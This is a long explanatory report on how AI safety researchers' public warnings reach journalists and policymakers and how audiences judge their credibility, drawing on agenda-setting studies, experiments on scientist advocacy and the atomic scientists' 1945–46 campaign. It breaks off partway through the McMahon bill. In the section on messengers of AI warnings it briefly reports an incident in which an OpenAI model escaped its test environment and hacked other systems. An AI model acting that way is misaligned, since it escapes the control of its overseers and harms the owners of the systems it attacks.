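# Public advocacy by AI safety researchers: its effect on journalists and policymakers, and how the advocates' credibility is judged

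## What counts as attention, influence and credibility

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Since 2023 many of them have also campaigned in public, through open letters, forecasts, testimony to legislators and resignations from AI companies. People who follow the field disagree about whether the campaigning works, partly because they define success differently.

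In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. AI researchers and chief executives signed it. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), much of the media attention that followed went to long-term risks and fears of human extinction. The letter got a great deal of newspaper coverage, but the pause it asked for never happened. Its influence is harder to judge, because neither result shows whether the politicians who later wrote rules for AI would have written different ones without it.

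The campaigners belong to the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, nonprofits and funders working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of its money and many of its staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The campaigners' gravest warning is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They fear that companies will build a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. Some add that AI systems may soon develop better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement that would speed up progress and leave governments little time to react. Other AI researchers reject this emphasis. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the 2023 letter with a statement asking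 for a focus on concrete short-term risks. Bruinsma and colleagues include job losses, misinformation and biased systems in that category.

Many safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know things that outsiders don't, but they owe the company confidentiality and often hold shares in it, and journalists may take whatever they say as the company's view. Some resign to be free of those ties. Others leave because they no longer believe the company will act on the danger, and a few, like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, use their resignation as a public warning.

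Attention here means media coverage, searches, views and mentions by officials. It does not imply agreement or action. Influence means a change in a decision that would not have happened, or not at that time, without the advocacy.

### Five steps from a warning to an effect

1. News coverage: journalists report the warning or the danger behind it.
2. Mention by officials: a legislator, minister or regulator refers to it in a speech, a hearing or a document.
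3. A place on the agenda: an institution with the power to act gives the matter some of its time, for instance when a committee takes up a bill.
4. A decision: a legislature passes the bill, an agency issues an order, or a company changes what it does.
5. A rule that lasts: the decision survives lawsuits and changes of government, and somebody enforces it.

Different people control each step, and they want different things. Editors want news, and a repeated warning is no longer new. A senator can easily mention extinction in a hearing, but committee time is scarce, and every bill that gets some displaces another. The losers of a vote will organise against the result. Keeping a rule in force takes money and staff for years after press coverage ends. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) accordingly treats adoption as a separate achievement, in which one idea wins formal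 approval over the others on the agenda. The losses also multiply, so if half of the warnings that cleared any one step went on to clear the next, only one in sixteen of those that reached the newspapers would become a lasting rule.

In Sweden, experts led the newspaper debate about AI while parliament stayed fairly quiet, and the binding law came from the European Union. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards, so more debate about AI did not necessarily mean more debate about the danger stressed in the 2023 letter. The sample is small, and Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

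Events also do not always follow the order of the list. An adviser may persuade a minister in private, without any press coverage, and coverage often results from a government's decision rather than leading to it.

### What news coverage does to its audience

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people and officials consider important. In 1972 McCombs and Shaw published what they regarded as a first test of it, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly settled on a candidate, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. The emphasis the news gave to the main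 issues correlated with the voters' judgments at +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be perfect agreement.

Those numbers are startlingly high, but they are limited evidence because they pool all the voters together and compare only a handful of issues. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations do not prove the effect. They could argue that the outlets were not simply copying local opinion, since none of the nine came from Chapel Hill. A common cause is harder to rule out, because the Vietnam War would have worried voters and filled front pages whatever editors chose to do. In a later review, McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of +.50 or higher, which are substantial but do not rule out a common cause either.

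Only an experiment could close that gap. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, spent years persuading mostly small American outlets to let them decide when to publish certain articles. For each experiment they picked one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and assembled a "pack" of two to five outlets. The pack chose a subject within that area and wrote its articles in advance. The researchers then selected two consecutive weeks that they expected to be quiet and similar, and flipped a coin to choose one. In the chosen week the outlets published and promoted their articles, usually starting on a Tuesday. In the other week they tried to publish no more than usual on the subject. Because the choice was random, a surprise event was equally likely to fall in either week.

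They ran 35 such experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published 7.72 articles in the policy area in an average control week and 10.66 in an average treated week, so the intervention added about three articles. On the first day, Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, King and colleagues counted 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or 10.4% of the whole week's. By the sixth day the effect had shrunk to roughly zero. The estimate is imprecise. To save money, the researchers added experiments until the result was statistically significant, and they say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate.

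The balance of opinion in the posts moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. King and colleagues had not designed the study to measure this precisely, and they warn that the shift may reflect who chose to speak up rather than anyone changing their mind. A later paper, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), bears on that doubt. It reports four experiments, run with a large German news site and just over 15,000 participants, that compared the effects of true and false stories. The stories had large effects on what readers took to be the facts, but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

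For AI advocates, this evidence is encouraging about attention but rather discouraging about much else. Three articles in small magazines can get thousands of people talking, and a warning on every front page may prompt far more discussion. But the discussion fades within days, readers may learn of a danger without wanting a new law, and posting on Twitter is very different from voting. Technology was also not among the eleven policy areas studied.

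### How attention meets policy, and what remains afterwards

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an account of the later steps in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explain it as three separate streams. The problem stream contains problems competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and draft solutions that people inside and outside government have been working on. The politics stream contains the national mood and other political conditions that affect which issues get attention. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, during which somebody can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who put time, energy and money into doing this policy entrepreneurs. They show officials that their favoured solution fits a problem the officials already have in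 mind. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* stresses that the window soon closes.

In Kingdon's model, a warning supplies only the problem. A month of headlines can pass without result if no one has a workable proposal ready, or if the governing party has no use for it. An obscure adviser with a finished draft may therefore matter more than a famous scientist on television. When applied to past events, the model can become circular, because the passage of a law is easily taken as proof that a policy window was open. DeLeo and colleagues also concede that scholars who use Kingdon's terms have often not shared his definitions.

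In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" and argued that swings in public concern reflect this cycle more than real conditions. In the first stage, a problem exists, but only a few experts are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some avoid the subject and others get bored, while a newer problem takes its place. In the fifth, the issue continues to receive a lower level of attention, with occasional revivals.

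Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Existential risk from AI only partly fits this description. Powerful companies do profit from the technology, but the feared catastrophe has not happened and would hurt everyone, and each new model gives journalists something new to write about. Attention may therefore fade later than Downs would suggest, or fade and return repeatedly.

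His more useful point for judging advocates is that governments set up agencies and programmes during a burst of public interest, and these nearly always outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of United States federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity then fell, but in five areas with data on both sides of the peak, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Peters and Hogwood admit that organisational changes are an imperfect measure of policy. Still, a short period of public alarm can have lasting effects if a legislature founds an agency or programme during it.

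### Credibility

Source credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker. It depends on perceived expertise (whether the speaker seems to know the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the speaker seems likely to tell the truth), and a speaker can have one without the other. For example, listeners may accept that a lab's chief scientist understands the technology but suspect the scientist of trying to sell it, or they may believe that a worried campaigner is honest but lacks expertise.

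Audiences tend to trust a statement against interest, a claim that puts its speaker at a disadvantage if others believe it. An engineer who calls the company's own product dangerous seems to have little to gain by lying. That judgment depends on identifying the speaker's interest correctly. Some critics of AI warnings hold that describing AI as terrifyingly powerful advertises the product, or that large companies want strict rules because small rivals could not afford to comply, which would be regulatory capture (regulation shaped to serve the firms it should control). An engineer who moves to a safety nonprofit also has a new interest, because the new salary depends on donors taking the danger seriously.

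A costly signal is an act that a person without the stated belief would be unlikely to perform, such as giving up shares. How much it should move an observer follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere person does it ÷ chance that an insincere person does it)

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a researcher is sincere. If one in five sincere researchers would give up the shares but only one in fifty insincere ones would, giving them up raises the odds to ten to one. If the researcher is already rich, or expects fame to make up for the loss, perhaps one in ten insincere researchers would do the same, and the odds rise only to two to one. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two rates determines how far the odds move. Even a very large sacrifice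 is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, since people have also made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

A more credible source is not always more persuasive. *When do sources persuade* reports an experiment in which researchers presented a made-up news outlet to randomly chosen readers as more or less credible, then showed them opinion pieces under its name. Presenting the outlet as more credible raised trust in it for up to ten days. It also made arguments somewhat more persuasive on the more partisan topics, but not on a less politicised one. This experiment tested an outlet rather than a person. Experiments on scientists who advocate also test whether the advocacy itself makes people believe them less.

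### What would have happened anyway

Advocates tend to speak when the public is already paying attention to AI. The 2023 letter came four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had already made AI a common topic of conversation. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research finding that coverage of generative AI jumped with major breakthroughs and policy debates. Accidents and elections can also increase coverage. News coverage that rises after an open letter might therefore have risen about as much without it. King and his colleagues could get round this problem by randomising, but nobody can do that for a letter that has already been published.

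Three checks help, but each has a limitation. The simplest is the order of events. A warning cannot have caused a bill that a legislator had already drafted, although it may have sped the bill up or changed a clause. The dates of drafts and amendments therefore matter more than the date of the final vote. Showing that the warning came first proves little by itself, because whatever prompted the warning, such as a product launch, also came before the vote and may have influenced legislators directly.

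Comparing a successful warning with similar ones that failed gives stronger evidence of influence. If equally eminent people gave much the same warning a year earlier, or in another country, and no decision followed, then something besides the warning made the difference, perhaps a scandal or a change of legislative majority. Failed warnings are hard to find because they leave only a few press cuttings, while successful campaigns are written about and commemorated. A collection of famous cases will therefore make advocacy look more powerful than it is.

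Participants' own accounts are the only direct evidence of why they acted, but they are also the easiest to distort. Politicians like to say that they listened to scientists, campaigners like to hear it, and both may forget that a lobbyist or a poll decided the matter. A memo written in the week of the decision therefore deserves more weight than a later memoir. An official who credits a warning is also more credible if they had some reason to play it down than if they share the credit for it.

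## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Many scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they campaign for a policy, and some keep quiet for that reason. Researchers can test whether advocacy lowers credibility by showing randomly chosen people the same scientist with and without the advocacy, then asking how credible the scientist seems. Hardly anyone had run such experiments until about ten years ago.

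### Backing a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the team recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The post came in six versions with different levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The versions ranged from plain information about climate change to support for a specific policy.

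ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of Dr. Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a post calling for more nuclear power plants. A post calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants was just as specific but did not lower his credibility, so the amount of advocacy does not explain the loss. Readers probably disliked nuclear power and found him less credible for supporting it.

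The experiment had only about 200 readers for each post, so it could easily have missed a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Nobody in the experiment argued against Dr. Wilson, as opponents would in real life. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

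In a follow-up in late 2015, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), the same group showed 2,453 American adults an extract from an invented newspaper article by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the dangers. Others also read a mild proposal, such as putting up signs about hand-washing, or a controversial one, such as requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot. Participants then rated him on an eight-point scale covering expertise, honesty, concern for society and similar qualities.

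Advocating compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility rating by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among the other controversial proposals, those on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference, and one to restrict building on the coast raised his rating by 0.26 points. None of the mild proposals lowered his rating, and two raised it. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data, which changed several figures but left every significant result in place.

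Beall and colleagues suggest that advocating flu shots hurt the scientist's credibility because the rule would have applied to every reader, whereas few people own land on the coast. If they are right, AI researchers can advocate laws that bind only a few frontier labs with less risk to their credibility, since those laws would require nothing of most voters. Advocating a law that restricted what people could do with their own chatbots might hurt their credibility much more.

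Readers found Dr. Wilson more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. Those who thought he wanted to persuade them did not find him less credible on any of the four subjects. These are correlations, because the experiment did not assign motives at random, and people who already like a speaker tend to credit him with good motives.

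### Endorsing a candidate

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 American adults, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement editorial, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and saw a screenshot of it. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

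News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their belief that it was unbiased by 0.63, both large effects. Biden supporters thought it slightly better informed (0.11) and about as unbiased as before. Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, while the Delta variant was spreading fast. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of the control group asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement.

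The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. Their ratings of how well informed scientists are fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their ratings of how unbiased scientists are fell by 0.16. Zhang found no clear evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of which candidate would have handled the pandemic better.

Zhang points out that the experiment shows how news of the endorsement can affect people who read it, not how the endorsement affected the country. He measured reactions only once, so they may have faded. *Nature* is also unusually famous, and an endorsement by an obscure researcher might not cause the same harm to other scientists. The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. A scientist whom everybody already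 considers partisan would therefore lose less trust by endorsing a candidate.

### Why a candidate may cost more than a policy

Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's result using a scale that Donner proposed. Scientists report facts at one end, recommend actions further along, and near the far end recommend political tactics for getting those actions, such as voting for a candidate. Donner expected the risk to a scientist's reputation to increase toward the far end.

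A more direct explanation is that a reader can reject a policy and still respect the scientist who proposed it, because they disagree on only one subject, and the scientist may know more about it. A candidate stands for positions on taxes, abortion, immigration and much else. When a scientist endorses a candidate, the candidate's opponents learn that the scientist is on the other side, on questions where scientific training gives no authority. They may then reasonably wonder whether the same loyalty affects the scientist's work.

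Nobody has properly tested whether backing a candidate affects a scientist's credibility differently from backing a bill. The existing experiments differ in too many ways to settle this: Kotcher's group used a climate post by an invented scientist in 2014, while Zhang used a real journal during the pandemic. A fair test would show some readers a scientist supporting a bill and show others the same scientist supporting a candidate who backs that bill. Weaker signals of partisanship also seem to reduce credibility. In another experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists viewed invented academic profiles. They rated politically neutral scientists the most credible, and their ratings fell steadily as the scientists' posts became more partisan in either direction.

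### Advisers who ignore their own advice

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, told people how much energy a climate researcher used in private life and then measured whether they would take the researcher's advice. They ran two large online surveys, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Americans were more likely to follow advice about personal energy use from researchers who had small carbon footprints. Participants' politics also affected their attitudes, but the researcher's sex made little difference.

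The surveys recorded what people said they intended to do, and people often behave less well than they say they will. The same researchers later found that a scientist's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the scientist advocated, and that it did much less damage to the scientist's credibility if the scientist had since reduced it.

AI researchers who call the technology a threat to humanity while helping to build it are in a similar position to climate scientists who fly. If the climate result carries over, resigning should repair some of the damage to their credibility. The comparison is loose, though, because researchers who leave a frontier lab give up inside knowledge of its models, while climate scientists lose no knowledge of the climate by not flying. Audiences might forgive researchers who stay because they value that knowledge.

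### What people say they want from scientists

When asked directly, people are generally comfortable with scientists taking part in politics. A 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that majorities of Germans, Americans and climate scientists supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. Her much larger survey of around 70,000 people, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to engage more in society and policymaking. According to Changemakr Asia, the questionnaire measured trust with twelve items on expertise, integrity, benevolence and openness.

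These answers can be reconciled with Zhang's experiment because the survey did not ask how people react when scientists' recommendations are unwelcome. Somebody who agrees that scientists should be more involved in policy probably imagines them recommending sensible things. In German surveys collected in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share of respondents who wanted political decisions based on science rose from 55.6% in September 2019, when the question concerned climate change, to 81% in April 2020, when it concerned the coronavirus. Agreement that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. Many people apparently want science to guide politicians without scientists getting involved in politics themselves.

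### Who delivers a warning about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about AI when it comes from a company head, an academic, a former employee and an activist. This is a serious gap because these are the people who issue the warnings.

The closest experiment is on a milder subject, AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a positive text on the subject, a negative one or nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. People who read nothing rated AI's effect at 8.5 on average, on a scale from −100 to +100. The negative text lowered that rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Of all the outcomes measured, the messenger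 significantly affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

This suggests that content matters more than the speaker, but the two speakers were fairly similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, and neither speaker had anything obvious to gain. A chief executive and an activist differ far more in what they know and what they want. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) also varied both the message and its source in an American survey. Its messages dealt with racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models, so it did not test warnings about loss of control.

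*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read either a magazine article that did not mention existential risk or a passage by one of three authors: Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a technologist; or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Because each author's passage was different, the design cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the argument.

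The only recent evidence on company heads comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. In July and August 2026 it played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script dropped the three men and described an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

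This is weak evidence, because Engagious does not describe assigning people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The finding about conservatives is still notable, because a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous would seem to be speaking against his own interest. The conservatives may have seen his interest differently, or they may dislike arguments from authority. Engagious also found that both groups supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may be able to win support for a law without persuading people that extinction is a real risk.

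In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), Americans trusted independent scientists on AI and distrusted chief executives. This suggests that academics make better messengers than company heads, although people who say they trust scientists may not change their minds when a scientist speaks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test on 1,063 people in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. A warning about extinction may therefore fail to persuade because of its subject, even if the audience thinks highly of the speaker.

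AI researchers can learn from the climate experiments that audiences do not penalize advocacy in itself, and that the particular proposal matters a good deal. But those experiments did not measure how much credibility AI researchers have to begin with. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, Dror Walter and colleagues found that people in an American panel that ran from 2023 to 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The public may blame a researcher who warns about AI along with the rest of the field, or may welcome a member of the field who admits the problem.

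### Crying wolf and taking sides

All these experiments measure reactions to one statement, usually within minutes, so they don't test two arguments against public warnings that concern effects over years. The first is that alarms that seem false will teach people to ignore later ones. The second is that the subject may become politicised, so that people accept or reject the danger according to their party. Andrew Critch and David Krueger make both arguments about AI in their 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

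Weather forecasters know most about false alarms, because they learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different rates of false warnings between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Presumably fewer people took shelter in those areas, though the study did not observe how people behaved.

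Other studies found less reason for concern about false alarms. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little to do with whether people evacuated. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, whereas telling volunteers the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

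There is evidence for the first argument, at least where false alarms are common and people can recognise them. People may not be able to recognise a false alarm about AI. A warning that AI may one day escape human control sets no date, so nobody can call it false because nothing has happened yet. A forecast that names a year is much easier to prove wrong. Even well-judged warnings will often look wrong. If a researcher correctly gives each of five independent dangers a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%. People who heard only "danger" may well feel misled when nothing happens, though they would have no reason to if they had heard "10%". This is a good reason for AI researchers to state probabilities, as weather forecasters do.

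People can also tire of warnings without any false alarm. In 2024 a technology journalist sympathetic to insiders who give early warnings wrote in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the AI safety argument had "begun to feel a bit tedious", and that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident two years later suggests that such boredom can lift quickly when something happens. Most people in Engagious' groups had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

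The evidence for the second argument is Zhang's experiment, in which one endorsement at least doubled the gap between the parties' trust in *Nature*. But it shows only that an endorsement can politicise a journal. In Kotcher's study, advocacy for a policy did not have the same effect on trust in climate scientists as a group, and climate change was already a party issue. Walter said, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, that AI had not become politicised in the United States by 2025, "at least not yet". University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) likewise found no polarisation over AI itself, but found a gap between the parties in trust that scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Researchers can avoid widening that gap by staying out of elections, but they have much less control over whether a party adopts or attacks their cause.

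### One researcher, three statements

An academic might begin a talk to 1,000 people, split evenly between supporters of the two main parties, by saying that advanced AI could escape human control and describing the evidence. In the climate and health experiments, this would be the information-only version, the baseline for comparison with the other versions.

Next she backs a bill that would require frontier labs to report dangerous incidents. If people see it as mild, the results of Beall and colleagues suggest that her credibility will stay the same or rise a little. If they find it as intrusive as compulsory flu shots, it might fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kotcher's results give no reason to expect that her colleagues will lose credibility.

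Suppose she then endorses a candidate for president because he supports the bill. If her audience reacts as Zhang's participants did to *Nature*'s endorsement, the 500 who support the other party will think her less well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and the 500 on her candidate's side will think her better informed by 0.11. The average loss of 0.37 is not enormously worse than the loss from backing an unpopular bill, but it is concentrated in one party. If 185 of the 500 in that party would have read an article by her before the endorsement, about 115 would read it afterward. Some distrust would also spread to colleagues who never endorsed anyone.

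These numbers are only a rough guide, because they come from different scales and a researcher's endorsement may not have the same effect as a famous journal's. Losing trust unevenly is a practical problem for the researcher if her bill needs votes from both parties, because the legislators she still has to persuade now represent the voters who trust her least. But her candidate might also win and sign the bill, a benefit that none of these experiments could measure.

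## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1954

In 1945 and 1946, scientists who had built the first atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project, the United States Army's secret wartime programme, tried to influence what the government did with their invention. The historian Donald Strickland judged this the first large confrontation between scientists and politicians in American history (quoted in Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). The case is useful for judging advocacy because much the same people tried private advice, a campaign for a law and a campaign for a treaty within about eighteen months, and only the campaign for the law succeeded.

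### Private advice, 1945

As Germany neared defeat, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory began to argue about how the Army should use the bomb and who should control it after the war (Smith, 1976, *Case study*). In June 1945 the laboratory's Committee on Political and Social Problems, seven people led by the physicist James Franck, finished a paper for the Secretary of War, now called *The "Franck Report"* (1945). The committee argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for a few years at most, since scientists in other countries knew the underlying physics, and that an arms race would certainly follow without international control. It also wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before dropping it on a city. In the preamble, the committee disclaimed any authority on national and international policy.

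Franck took the paper to Washington. The Interim Committee, the group advising President Truman on the bomb, reconsidered the question on 21 June and kept its earlier view that the bomb should be used. A panel of four scientists with better access, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, had advised the committee that they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

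Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. His first draft, dated 3 July, asked the president to rule out atomic bombs for the rest of the war, according to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*. The version that he and 69 colleagues signed two weeks later, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder. It accepted that an attack might be justified if the United States first published its peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. In a cover letter dated 4 July, Szilard told colleagues that they would have less excuse for silence than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. The same day, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser asking how to combat Szilard. The FBI was already following him. The petition went up through the Army, and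 Truman almost certainly never saw it.

Secrecy law kept both documents out of the newspapers and limited their readers to officials who were already committed to using the bomb, so we can learn little from them about whether their arguments could have persuaded anyone else. Fame and a personal meeting did not help much either. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most admired physicist alive after Einstein, took his worries about the bomb to Churchill before Hiroshima, and Churchill "harshly rebuffed" him, according to Gottfried in *Physicists in politics*.

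### The May-Johnson bill

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made atomic weapons a public subject. It also gave the scientists credibility that people who warn of a future danger rarely have, because it showed that the bomb worked and that these scientists were the people who understood it.

The War Department already had a bill, which two of its lawyers had drafted with the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it, and on 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would have created a part-time commission that owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and all the plants and technical information. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have done the daily work. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, military officers could have held those two posts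 in some circumstances, which made the civilian commission look like a front for the Army.

The scientists objected just as strongly to the secrecy rules, under which a physicist could have gone to prison for discussing his own research with a colleague. Garisto gives the penalty as up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum gives five years and $100,000. Groups in Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced enriched uranium, also complained that the commission would not answer to the president or anyone else, and could use its own security rules to hide its mistakes.

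May held a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves spoke for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed the government's wartime research. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The country's best-known scientists were therefore mostly on the losing side, and their prominence did not decide the argument.

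### How the scientists campaigned

The Army had unintentionally made the opposition easy to organise by gathering most of the country's nuclear physicists in a few laboratories, where they got to know each other and came to dislike Groves. Some had political experience from a left-wing association of scientific workers in the 1930s. In October 1945 the Chicago group sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Los Alamos was slow to join because so many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. On 16 October the Los Alamos physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote to Chicago that his colleagues still did not all agree. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

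Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey had meanwhile met members of Congress to attack the one-day hearing as an abuse. May gave way and added a second day on 18 October, when Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill would drive young scientists out of the field. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that protests from scientists had flooded May's committee, which had started to rewrite the bill. The article also said some scientists were talking of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Others gave statements to the press, including Urey, who called for a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons.

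In November the local groups formed a national federation, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. It could not have reached many voters by itself, but the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a large trade union federation) also backed civilian control, and they had members in every congressional district. The Chicago scientists also got legal help from Edward Levi, a law professor.

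According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of the movement, the scientists told the public that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Those claims concern international control, and they don't show that civilians would run a laboratory better than the military. The scientists' case against the May-Johnson bill depended more on their own working conditions. They had an obvious interest in fewer security rules and more money for basic research, so they were not arguing against their own interest. In 1962 the political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, that scientists argue about politics as passionately as other people and that their political advice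 needs testing like anyone else's.

### The McMahon bill and what Congress did to it

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. In the Senate, Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had secured the chairmanship of a new special committee on atomic energy. He chose Condon as its scientific adviser, and the senators spent weeks learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement bill. It put five full-time civilians in charge of producing fissionable material and of making and storing weapons, and it included support for the spread of scientific and technical information.

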